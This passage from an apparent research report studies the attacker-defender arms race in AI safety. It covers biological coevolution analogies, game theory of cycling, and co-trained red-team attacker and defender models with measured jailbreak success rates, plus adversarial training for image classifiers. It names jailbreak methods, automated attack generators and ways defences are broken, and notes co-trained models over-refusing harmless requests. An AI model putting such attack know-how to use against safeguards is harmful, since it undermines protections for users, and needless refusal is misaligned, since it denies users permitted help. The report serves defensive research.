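The result is less consistent than the averages suggest. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11. The effect was statistically significant in the first core, where Decaestecker and colleagues had three parasite samples per slice, but not in the second, where they had one. The pattern also depended on slice thickness. When they simulated a matching-allele race, parasites from the near future did best if each sample came from one generation, and contemporary parasites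 did best only after averaging over about as many generations as a slice contained.

The parasites did become more harmful over time. More recent ones produced more spores and reduced the water fleas' fertility by more, even though infectivity stayed the same. Attacks on AI systems could likewise do more harm without succeeding more often. An agent that attackers can hijack as often as they could last year's chatbot is a bigger problem if it also has access to the user's bank account.

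Biology also has cases where one side wins. In early experiments with *E. coli* and various phages, coevolution stopped after at most one and a half rounds, because the bacteria became resistant in a way the phages couldn't overcome. Koskella and Brockhurst explain that a bacterium can escape by losing or changing the molecule that a phage attaches to. Many mutations will do that, but only a few mutations in the phage let it attach again. An AI developer can similarly remove a tool that attackers misuse, although the user loses the tool as well.

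Even that kind of victory may be temporary. In a later experiment, one phage evolved the ability to attach to a different molecule, and an extended arms race followed. Anyone who had stopped the experiment before the phage changed would have concluded that the defender had won.

### Coevolution in computers

Computer scientists started using coevolution deliberately in the 1990s. In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. Networks that evolved against unchanging test lists tended to get stuck on solutions that were good but not the best, so Hillis let the test lists evolve too, as "parasites" that did well when they exposed a mistake. His best network for 16 numbers needed 65 comparisons without the parasites and 61 with them, one more than the best design known at the time. Hillis wanted only the networks, so the contest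 was useful to him whichever side was ahead. A developer that runs an attack generator against its own model benefits in the same way.

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller studied how to measure progress using simulated pursuers and evaders. A pursuer's score against current evaders can stay flat while both improve, and it can rise just because the evaders have become worse. Cliff and Miller therefore tested current individuals against their opponents' ancestors, as in a time-shift experiment. This was much easier than with bacteria because a computer can store every generation exactly.

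Progress in such simulations doesn't require steady escalation. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), simulated prey coevolving with predators developed increasingly intelligent behaviour, even though both sides switched strategies instead of pushing one to extremes.

A more recent experiment used a language model to write the competitors. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, worked with Core War, a game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and an evolutionary program kept the best of several different kinds. In each round, the aim was to find the warrior w that did best against earlier winners:

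w_t = the w that maximizes average Fitness(w; w_0, …, w_(t−1))

The researchers never updated the old winners, so by round ten a new warrior had to cope with ten fixed opponents. They also ran versions in which each new warrior faced only the latest winner or the last few.

Training against one fixed opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, these warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the programs, but each one alone managed only 27.9%. They resemble a model that has learned to resist one attack generator but still fails against others.

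Over repeated rounds, warriors improved against human-written programs not used in training, even when each new warrior faced only the latest winner. Across 96 runs with different starting points, the winners also became more alike in performance, though not in code. The convergence was weak, and at the rate Kumar and colleagues measured, it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete.

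They then looked for cycles of three, where warrior a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Keeping ten rounds of old opponents instead of one reduced the number of such cycles by 77%. The versions that kept few rounds also became more capable while producing many more cycles, so a contest can escalate and cycle at once. These results may not carry over to red-teaming, because every warrior both attacks and defends under the same rules, while a jailbreak doesn't need to defend itself.

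### What the view predicts for AI

On the Red Queen view of AI, current attackers will succeed against current models at a roughly constant rate, even though both keep improving. The cost of the contest changes instead. Suppose an attacker who spends $1,000 succeeds in 5% of cases this year. If the attacker and the developer each spend ten times as much next year and the rate is still 5%, neither has gained, but the contest has become ten times as expensive. A better attack generator could also make the contest cheaper for both sides without changing who wins.

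The two public competitions from 2025 look a bit like this. Each set current attackers against mostly current models, and the success rate barely changed, from about one in 29 attempts in the spring to about one in 31 late in the year. However, the second contest had different scenarios and stricter rules for success, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

If old attacks succeed less often against newer models, that is consistent with the Red Queen view. Past parasites do worse than contemporary ones in escalating races, and often in cycling races too. The age of the attacks may partly explain why GPT-5.6 withstood all the replayed attacks from 2025 but not all those from early 2026, though the two tests selected and counted attacks differently. Stronger evidence against the view would be that attackers succeed less often even when they can retrain against each new model, while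 spending no more than before.

At least one developer plans on the assumption that attackers will keep adapting. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic commits to maintaining rigorous protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, but states that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. This fits the Red Queen view, in which a developer can promise to keep working on its defenses but can't promise how well they will hold up against attackers.

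In October 2026, Anthropic also compared an automated red-teaming system with people who had tried to get past its biological-weapons filters for rewards. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. Anthropic hasn't yet published how the results changed between generations, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the filters became harder to get past. It does suggest that both attackers and defenders may soon have to work much faster.

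### Where the analogy breaks down

A population can't prepare for a parasite that doesn't exist yet, and in the bacteria experiments nobody checks a mutation before it spreads. A developer, however, can repair a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests.

Developers can also keep defences that nobody currently needs, which should make a well-organized developer less prone to cycling than a population of water fleas. Once a parasite becomes rare, its hosts tend to lose a defence against it that takes a lot of resources to maintain, which is why old parasites can return. A developer can store every attack it has seen and include some of them in each new round of training, much as Kumar and colleagues kept old warriors. Old attacks take up training time, and a model may still forget how to resist them, but the developer can at least measure that loss and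 correct it.

Attackers can plan and keep records too. An attacker can easily store thousands of old jailbreaks and try them on every new model. Parasites that adapt to new hosts often lose the ability to infect former ones, but an attacker who learns a new method keeps the old ones. If a developer stops guarding against an old attack, somebody may notice within hours instead of generations.

Differences between hosts also help protect the population. A parasite that infects one water flea may fail against the next, and rare types survive while the population recovers. A popular AI model lacks this protection because millions of users may share exactly the same model. An attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others until the developer changes them all.

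## When attacker and defender trained together settle, and when they cycle

Whether a contest settles depends on the rewards available to each side and how each side learns. Biologists have to infer the rewards from long experiments, but a developer that trains an attacker and a defender together sets them, so it can use game theory to work out whether the contest should settle or cycle.

### Best responses and equilibrium

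If the attacker wants the highest possible attack success rate (ASR) and the defender wants the lowest, they are playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that does best against the other side's current strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing alone.

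In this invented game, the defender can choose a broad defence that blocks nearly everything and carries no penalty. The entries are attack success rates (ASRs).

| | Narrow defence | Broad defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 4% |
| Attack B | 40% | 8% |

The broad defence is better whatever the attacker does, so the defender adopts it. The attacker's best response is then B. Neither side can gain by switching after that, so the game settles at 8%.

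The game changes if guarding against one attack weakens the model against the other:

| | Guard against A | Guard against B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 70% |
| Attack B | 50% | 10% |

If the attacker uses A, the defender guards against A. The attacker then switches to B, the defender guards against B, and the attacker goes back to A. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, but the game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random with particular probabilities. If the defender guards against A with probability q, attack A succeeds at a rate of 0.1q + 0.7(1 − q) and attack B at 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q). Both rates are 34% when q is 0.6. In equilibrium, the defender guards against A with this probability, and the attacker uses A 40% of the time and B 60%.

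A developer gets the 34% ASR only if its product actually mixes the two defences. Once attackers notice, a product that always guards against A has an ASR of 50%, and one that always guards against B has an ASR of 70%. Mixing protects less against an attacker who can retry. If the product picks its defence afresh for each try, an attacker with two tries succeeds at least once 56% of the time.

### Why small steps can go in circles

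Models don't jump straight to a best response. Training changes their settings in small steps along the gradient, the direction that improves the result fastest. The standard example of what can go wrong is the function f(x, y) = xy. The defender controls x and wants f to be low, while the attacker controls y and wants it to be high. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither side can change f alone. With steps of size 0.1, taken by both sides at once, the rules are

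new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

While x is positive, the attacker raises y. A positive y makes the defender lower x until it is negative, which makes the attacker lower y, and so on round the equilibrium. One loop takes about 63 steps. The squared distance from the equilibrium after a step is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

because the terms containing xy cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by the square root of 1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps the two sides are 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started.

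Smaller steps reduce the drift. With steps of 0.01, the same path takes 1,000 steps and the distance grows by only 5%. If the two sides take turns, so that the attacker responds to the defender's new x, the path stops spiralling outward and circles at roughly the same distance.

Language models are far more complicated than xy, and their training problems have many peaks and valleys. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that cycling also occurs in a large class of games with this feature. It points to modified training rules that can help, such as negative momentum, which subtracts part of the previous step from the current one.

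### Averages can settle while the latest model does not

In the xy example, the point reached after 100 steps is 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting point, but the average of all the points is only about 0.26 times as far, because points on opposite sides of the loop cancel out.

The general version of this result uses regret, which is how much better a player would have done per round, on average, by always playing the best single strategy in hindsight. A no-regret learning rule brings regret towards zero over time, whatever the opponent does. Suppose both sides have used such rules for a long time, the ASR has averaged 34%, and each side's regret is at most one percentage point. Then no single attack would have averaged more than 35% against the defender's past choices, and no single defence would have held the attacker's past choices to an average below 33%. The two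 histories, treated as mixed strategies, are therefore almost an equilibrium. This result applies only to the histories as a whole and does not constrain either side's latest strategy.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses how the players' latest strategies change under a family of no-regret rules. Under these rules, each player favours strategies that have done well so far, with an extra term that discourages early commitment to any one of them. If the equilibrium mixes all the available strategies, as in the game with the trade-off, play from almost any starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. This holds even if the two sides use different rules from the family. If the equilibrium leaves some strategies out, the players abandon those and circle among the rest. Play can converge only if the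 game has a single equilibrium with no mixing, as the game with the broad defence does. The family includes a standard model of natural selection, so matching-allele parasites and co-trained models can cycle for the same mathematical reason.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume infinitely small steps. In ordinary training, the no-regret guarantee holds only if the steps shrink over time. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the average in the xy example eventually drifts away too, and after 1,000 steps it is 1.4 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting point was.

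This is awkward for developers, who normally deploy the latest model. In the game with the trade-off, all the defender's past versions together might hold attackers to a 34% success rate, while the newest version alone lets through 50% or 70% of attacks. A developer could serve users a random mix of saved versions, but would then have to run several models. It could also average the versions' weights into a single model, which would take less compute to run. But the theory is about averages of behaviour, and a neural network with averaged weights may not behave like a mixture of the originals.

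### Strength and cycles in the same contest

Most contests mix escalation and cycling. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any symmetric zero-sum game, in which both sides have the same options, is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a transitive game, every player has a rating, and the result depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. In a cyclic game, each player's wins and losses average out to zero, as in rock-paper-scissors.

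In an invented example with three players, player 1 beats player 2 in 80% of games, player 2 beats player 3 in 80%, and players 1 and 3 each win half their games. In percentage points above 50%, those results are +30, +30 and 0. Averaging each player's results over the group, including a 0 for playing itself, gives ratings of +10, 0 and −10. The difference between two players' ratings is the predicted result, so player 1 should beat player 2 by 10, player 2 should beat player 3 by 10, and player 1 should beat player 3 by 20. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a perfect cycle, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by 20.

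Self-play works well when the transitive part is large, because a version that beats its predecessor then also beats all the earlier ones. When the cyclic part dominates, each new version can beat the last one without being better overall.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, describe games as shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of cycles among players of that strength, so a top that is widest in the middle has the most cycles at middling strength. They prove that a wide class of games has this shape, and they tested nine real games. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found the same pattern in records of real play. Cycles were most common among players who won 40% to 60% of their games on average, and rarer among weaker and stronger players. A training run might therefore cycle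 at middling strength and later improve beyond it.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to red-teaming. An attacker and a defender have different options, so the game isn't symmetric, and Balduzzi and colleagues exclude such games from their theorem. The top also narrows only if the best strategies beat nearly everything. For a defender, such a strategy would be a model that resists almost any attack and still does its job, and nobody knows whether one is possible.

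### Training against a population

A common remedy for cycling is to train against many past opponents instead of the latest one. The general method is called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), and Balduzzi and colleagues credit it to a 2017 paper by Lanctot and others. For an attacker and a defender, it has four steps:

1. Test every saved attacker against every saved defender.
2. Work out the equilibrium mix of the saved versions.
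3. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mix and a new defender against the attackers' mix.
4. Save both and repeat until neither newcomer does better than the versions already saved.

In the game with the trade-off, suppose the only saved versions are an attacker that uses A and a defender that guards against A. The next attacker learns to use B. The attackers' best mix is now to use B all the time, so the next defender learns to guard against B. Once all four versions are saved, the equilibrium mix gives an ASR of 34%, and no new attacker or defender can improve on it. If each side had always trained against only the latest opponent, the two would still be cycling.

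Balduzzi and colleagues tested several versions of PSRO on two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, and all of them did much better than self-play. Training against every past player equally worked about as well as training against the equilibrium mix, which is useful for a developer that can't practically calculate that mix.

The population has to be large and varied enough to cover the cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) cites simulations in which more cyclic games needed larger populations, although in its own chess data the size of the largest group of cycling strategies didn't always predict the number needed. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), methods that fail to find different kinds of strategy get trapped in small cycles that are easy to exploit, so fifty saved attackers that all use the same trick would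 be little better than one.

The best-known example of training against a population of opponents is the league DeepMind built for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The main players trained against frozen copies of earlier players, while separate "exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses, much as an attack generator does. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders for similar reasons.

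### A safety guarantee and what it assumes

Researchers have recently tried co-training on language models. *ACEA* (2026) lists five systems that train a red attacker and a blue defender together, some using one model for both roles and some using two. Self-RedTeam, from Liu, Jiang and colleagues' *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026), has the strongest theoretical claim of the five and trains a single model to attack itself.

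They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. In the proof, an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores zero or more, and a plain refusal scores zero. If the equilibrium defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. But the defender could score zero by refusing everything, so it wouldn't be playing a best response and the pair wouldn't be at equilibrium.

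"Safe" in this theorem means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that fool the reward model. The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, while real models sample their answers. For a sampling model, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. A defender whose answers score +0.5 90% of the time and −1 the other 10% meets that condition, with an average of +0.35. An attacker with ten tries would still get at least one unsafe answer 65% of the time.

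Liu and colleagues also penalize refusals of harmless requests, because a developer doesn't want a model that refuses everything. In an appendix, they treat this as a restriction on which defenders are allowed and state that the theorem still applies. But the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction rules out. The proof needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, which is possible only if the model can always tell the two apart.

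Liu and colleagues say the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Their experiments suggest that training moved partway toward one. They trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each round, the model rewrites a request as an attack and then answers it, and a separate classifier scores the exchange. Half the original requests are harmless, and the attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse one of those.

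Self-play cut the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. A version trained only as a defender, on fixed attacks, reached 50.5%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had posted online, the two methods were about equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%. Both versions also practised ordinary conversation during training. Without that practice, self-play cut the WildJailbreak rate further, to 27.2%, but the model's score for following instructions fell from 36.9 to 21.0.

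Co-training also made the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic out of 35. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The defender had not reached an equilibrium, since an equilibrium defender would have resisted outside attackers. Its success rate levelled off near 100% during training, but outside attackers did much better than the model's own. X-Teaming, a system that plans attacks over several turns of conversation, still broke the 14-billion-parameter model in 66% of cases, down from 76%, and the 7-billion-parameter one in 80%, down from 88%. Training stopped after 200 steps, and a longer run might have got closer to equilibrium or started to cycle.

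### Two models with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) argues that red-teaming shouldn't be zero-sum. Suppose the defender is rewarded for deflecting a harmful request, which means steering the user towards safe information on the same subject. If the attacker earns exactly what the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which isn't a good deflection. The attacker then learns to cause gibberish instead of finding real jailbreaks.

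AdvGame gives the attacker its own objective. The attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish achieves neither, so it no longer earns a reward. AdvGame also uses separate models for the attacker and defender, since a model that can write good attacks when asked is by definition unsafe. A judge picks the better of two replies or two attacks, which language models do more reliably than assigning scores.

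Both sides pay a penalty for moving far from the models they started as. This can make a cycling game converge. In the xy example, a penalty that pulls x and y towards zero with strength 0.1 changes the rules to

new x = x − 0.1 × (y + 0.1x)

new y = y + 0.1 × (x − 0.1y)

Each step then multiplies the squared distance by 0.99² + 0.1², or 0.9901. After 100 steps the distance is 61% of what it was, instead of 164% without the penalty. The disadvantage is that the equilibrium of the penalized game is a compromise with the starting models. An outside attacker has no reason to accept such a penalty, and Wen and colleagues dropped it when they trained RL-Hammer. A defender that is safe at the penalized equilibrium may therefore not be safe against an attacker trained without the penalty.

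AdvGame also keeps a running average of each model's weights. It uses the averaged models to generate the training text and returns them at the end. The idea comes from an algorithm called Nash-MD, for which there is a proof that both the latest version and the average converge to the equilibrium. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of every possible text separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

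Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with AdvGame and compared the results with Self-RedTeam. They attacked the Qwen models with PAIR, which rewrites its attacks after each failure. PAIR succeeded on 45.0% of requests to the original model, 37.2% to the Self-RedTeam model and 7.2% to the AdvGame model. AdvGame did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against a search method that adds unreadable text, which succeeded on 25.3% of requests to the AdvGame model and 23.4% to the Self-RedTeam model. This is unsurprising, because the penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to normal language and its defender trains only against that attacker.

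The Llama version became more cautious, answering only 69.9% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, down from 98.8%. The Qwen version answered 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough difficult harmless requests for the defender to learn from.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time. With an attacker that learned only the correct format, the Qwen defender's ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Without the averaged models, it rose to 49.5%. Averaging mattered much more than improving the attacker, as one might expect if the latest models were cycling. But when they used GRPO, the algorithm behind most recent attack generators, generating text with the averaged models made the defender worse, raising its ASR on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 14.9% to 33.6%. Averaging may suit only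 one of the two training methods, so these results aren't clear evidence of cycling.

GRPO was unstable even without averaging. The rewards fluctuated widely, and the defender's declined during training.

### Co-training with GRPO

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, got GRPO to work in a system called AdvGRPO. They first train the attacker against GPT-4.1, then alternate between training the attacker and training a defender, ten steps at a time. Each side has several rewards, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and AdvGRPO puts them on a common scale before adding them up so that none dominates the total.

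The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against each defender built from Qwen2.5-7B. The two papers used different judges, and their scores for the same original model differ a lot.

| Defender | Scored by | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
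| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Original model | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

AdvGame looks strongest, but its lead over AdvGRPO is uncertain because the judges differed. Self-RedTeam did better on DAN in its own paper's tests, where the rate fell from 39.0% to 22.2%. Within AdvGRPO, the larger attacker produced the more robust defender on all three sets, which supports the view that training against a better attacker produces a better defender. However, that defender answered only 88.8% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, while the one trained against the smaller attacker answered 95.6%.

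Bullwinkel and colleagues report that both sides' rewards fluctuated and then converged after about 500 steps. When the attacker started without earlier training, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. Across three runs of 300 steps, the average attack success rate against this defender on WildJailbreak was 32.1%, compared with 21.8% for the full method, and the results varied much more from run to run.

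The convergence may also be less reassuring than it looks, because the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. An entropy bonus like PISmith's increased variety only slightly. Another method kept the wording varied but left the main strategy unchanged. With so few kinds of attack, the rewards would level off whether or not the defender could resist others, and the weak DAN results suggest it often couldn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the solution is to reward new strategies directly or to train against a varied set of defenders.

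### When to expect convergence, and how to detect cycling

Attacker and defender should settle if some defence works against every attack without weakening the model elsewhere. They may also settle if training takes small enough steps and keeps both close to their starting points. If every defence involves a trade-off, the latest versions will probably keep cycling, but a population of versions can still converge as long as it includes all the main kinds of attack. In each case the attacker must be good enough to find its best response, or the defender will settle against an attacker that poorly represents its real opponents. The game also has to stay the same, because giving an agent a new tool makes new attacks possible, and the old equilibrium may no longer hold.

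Reward curves don't reliably distinguish these cases, because a flat curve may also mean that the attacker is stuck or, as in the pursuit simulations, that both sides are still changing. A better test is to run every saved attacker against every saved defender, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red's training method. The results can then be split into average strength and a remainder, much like the three players' results earlier.

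In the game with the trade-off, attack A succeeds 40% of the time on average, the defence against A lets through 30% of attacks on average, and the overall average is 35%. If only average strength mattered, attack A would succeed against that defence 40 + 30 − 35 = 35% of the time. It actually succeeds 10% of the time, and the remainder of 25 points is larger than the 10-point difference between the two attacks' averages. In the game with the broad defence, the remainder is only 6 points, while the two defences' averages differ by 44. A large remainder means that success depends heavily on the particular pairing of attack and defence, which makes cycling possible. Cycling has happened if early attackers beat late defenders after failing against those in between.

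Testing a defender against saved attackers can't reveal a weakness that none of them found. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems worse than the others may belong to a cycle that is only partly visible. The remedy is to freeze each saved defender and train a fresh attacker against it, using the same budget each time. Exploitability is the amount by which the fresh attacker's ASR exceeds the equilibrium ASR, and it measures how far the defender is from equilibrium. In the game with the trade-off, exploitability is 16 points for a defender that always guards against A, 36 for one that always guards against B, and zero for the equilibrium mix.

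Nobody knows the equilibrium ASR for a real model, but a developer can still plot the fresh attackers' success against each saved defender in turn. If the defender is settling, their success should fall and then stay low. If it is cycling, their success will keep rising and falling, and they will keep rediscovering strategies that earlier defenders had learned to resist.

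## What repeated adversarial training achieved in image recognition and Go

Researchers were training models on attacks, and then attacking the trained models, long before chatbots became popular. Image recognition has the longest record, with a precise definition of an attack and a standard test that allows results to be compared across years. The record in Go is shorter but more relevant to this report, because the attackers are trained models and their targets play better than any human.

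### The attack inside the training loop

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues described a fast way to produce such images and proposed training on them. In 2017 Mądry's group strengthened the method by repeating the attack step several times, to get closer to the allowed change that most increases the classifier's loss.

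Both methods use the gradient of the loss. For every colour value in an image, it shows whether a small increase would make the classifier's answer worse or better. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 8. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the version that most leading teams now use:

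1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient for every colour value.
3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut any change larger than 8 back to 8.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten moves, then train the classifier to label the resulting image correctly.

In symbols, with δ for the change to one colour value, each move is

new δ = clip(δ + 2 × sign(gradient), −8, 8)

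A value that starts 5 above the original goes to 7. If the gradient still points upward, the next step would take it to 9, but the limit holds it at 8. If the gradient then reverses, the value drops to 6.

Goodfellow's method makes only one move, which is fast but assumes that the gradient points the same way across the whole permitted range. A classifier can learn to make that assumption false without becoming more robust. Ten smaller moves can follow the gradient as it changes, but according to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training step then takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

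### Defences that only blocked the search

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation than adversarial training, but several that had seemed to work were later broken. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that gradients can't pass through. Images that would fool the classifier still existed, but the attack couldn't find them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the blocked steps with smooth approximations and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on making the gradient useless.

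Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, whose creators had all tried to attack them adaptively. Nasr and colleagues later repeated this exercise with 12 language-model defences.

The field responded with a common test, AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods so that a defence that only obstructs one of them should fail against another. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it to score every model. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) explains that combining attacks matters because a model trained on images from one attack method can overfit to that method. But AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so a model's score on it is an upper limit on how well the model would do against the best possible attack.

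### Thirty points in seven years

Mądry's 2017 model labelled about 45% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. By 2023 the record on AutoAttack was 71%, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.7%. The best RobustBench model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) scores 75.3%. The RobustBench leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so either progress has nearly stopped or researchers have lost interest in the test.

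Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a simple problem remained unsolved, and in particular whether more computing power would solve it. They trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted the results to a formula for the loss:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of adjustable settings in the model and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Making the model and the dataset larger shrinks the first two terms but not E. The full version also accounts for the quality of the artificial images, because poor ones raise E.

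According to the formula, earlier record-holders had used models too large for their training data. With a better balance, a model less than a third of the size beat the previous record using the same amount of computation. The team's best model processed 500 million images in training, mostly artificial ones, compared with 50,000 in the original CIFAR-10 training set. It used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, a huge amount for recognizing objects such as cats and trucks, and improved the record by about three percentage points.

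Even with unlimited data of perfect quality, the formula predicts that accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%. Reaching the human level would take about 10^30 operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. This is up to a billion times the computation their best model used. Extrapolating over so many orders of magnitude is risky, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, reaching the human level would still be impractical without better methods.

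To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. They got about 64% right, roughly 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people would also recognize every image the model got right, human accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. The ceiling seems to exist because some attacks change what a picture shows. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognizable or the picture now clearly showed something else. Without those images, the model scores 79.5% and people about 96.5%.

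This study was very small, and its comparison favoured people because the attacks were designed against the model. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain to design equally good attacks on a person. But the study shows that a test can make a defence look worse than it is by counting inputs that are no longer valid attacks. Language-model tests have a similar problem when an attack generator rewords a harmful request until it is harmless.

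### What the robustness cost

Robust classifiers make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, while the best ordinary model manages 99.5%. That is about 13 times as many errors. Suppose all errors are equally bad and the ordinary model fails on every attacked image. If a is the share of images that attackers have altered, the two models get equally many right when

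99.5 × (1 − a) = 93.6 × (1 − a) + 75.3 × a

which gives a = 7.3%. An owner who expects fewer attacks than that would do better with the ordinary model, unless the attacked images matter more than the rest.

Part of the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models comes from better designs among the ordinary models. In Bunzel's comparison, robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, compared with 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the matched gap was 17.5 points. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel matched across four tests, only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points.

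The protection is also narrow. RobustBench keeps a separate ranking for changes with a small total size, because training against one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. In 2018, Schott and colleagues tested Mądry's classifier for handwritten digits. It had been trained against small changes to every pixel, but it was easier to fool than an undefended classifier when the attacker changed only a few pixels by a lot. The training had worked for the S that Mądry chose in the formula, but the attacker had used a different S.

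### Why image researchers kept searching instead of training generators

In 2017 Baluja and Fischer proposed learned attack generators called adversarial transformation networks, which turn an ordinary image into an attack in one pass. In 2018 Xiao and colleagues introduced AdvGAN, in which a second network checks that the attacked images still look natural. AdvGAN took first place in a public contest to fool Mądry's digit classifier without access to it, but the classifier still labeled about 93% of the images correctly. Today's leading classifiers train on attacks from the ten-move search.

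The earlier break-even formula, N = F / (s − g), suggests why. A search takes ten forward and backward runs of the classifier, and a generator that needs one or two runs saves at most about nine-tenths of that. The classifier also changes after every training step, so F would recur throughout training. The generator's attacks would probably be weaker training material too, because the gradient gives the best direction for the current image and classifier, while a generator has to estimate it from its earlier training.

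Text reverses most of these conditions. A word can't be changed slightly, the way a colour value can be raised by 2, so text has no equivalent of the small steps that make the image search work. A program can use the gradient to estimate which word to swap, but the estimate is unreliable over such a large change, so the program has to run the model on many candidates to find out which help. For an agent, each run may also involve a series of actions before anyone knows whether the attack worked. This makes s large, and outsiders often have no access to the gradient. Generators therefore save far more for text than they did for images, but the same difficulties mean that developers of language models have never had an attack as reliable as the one image researchers train against.

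### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

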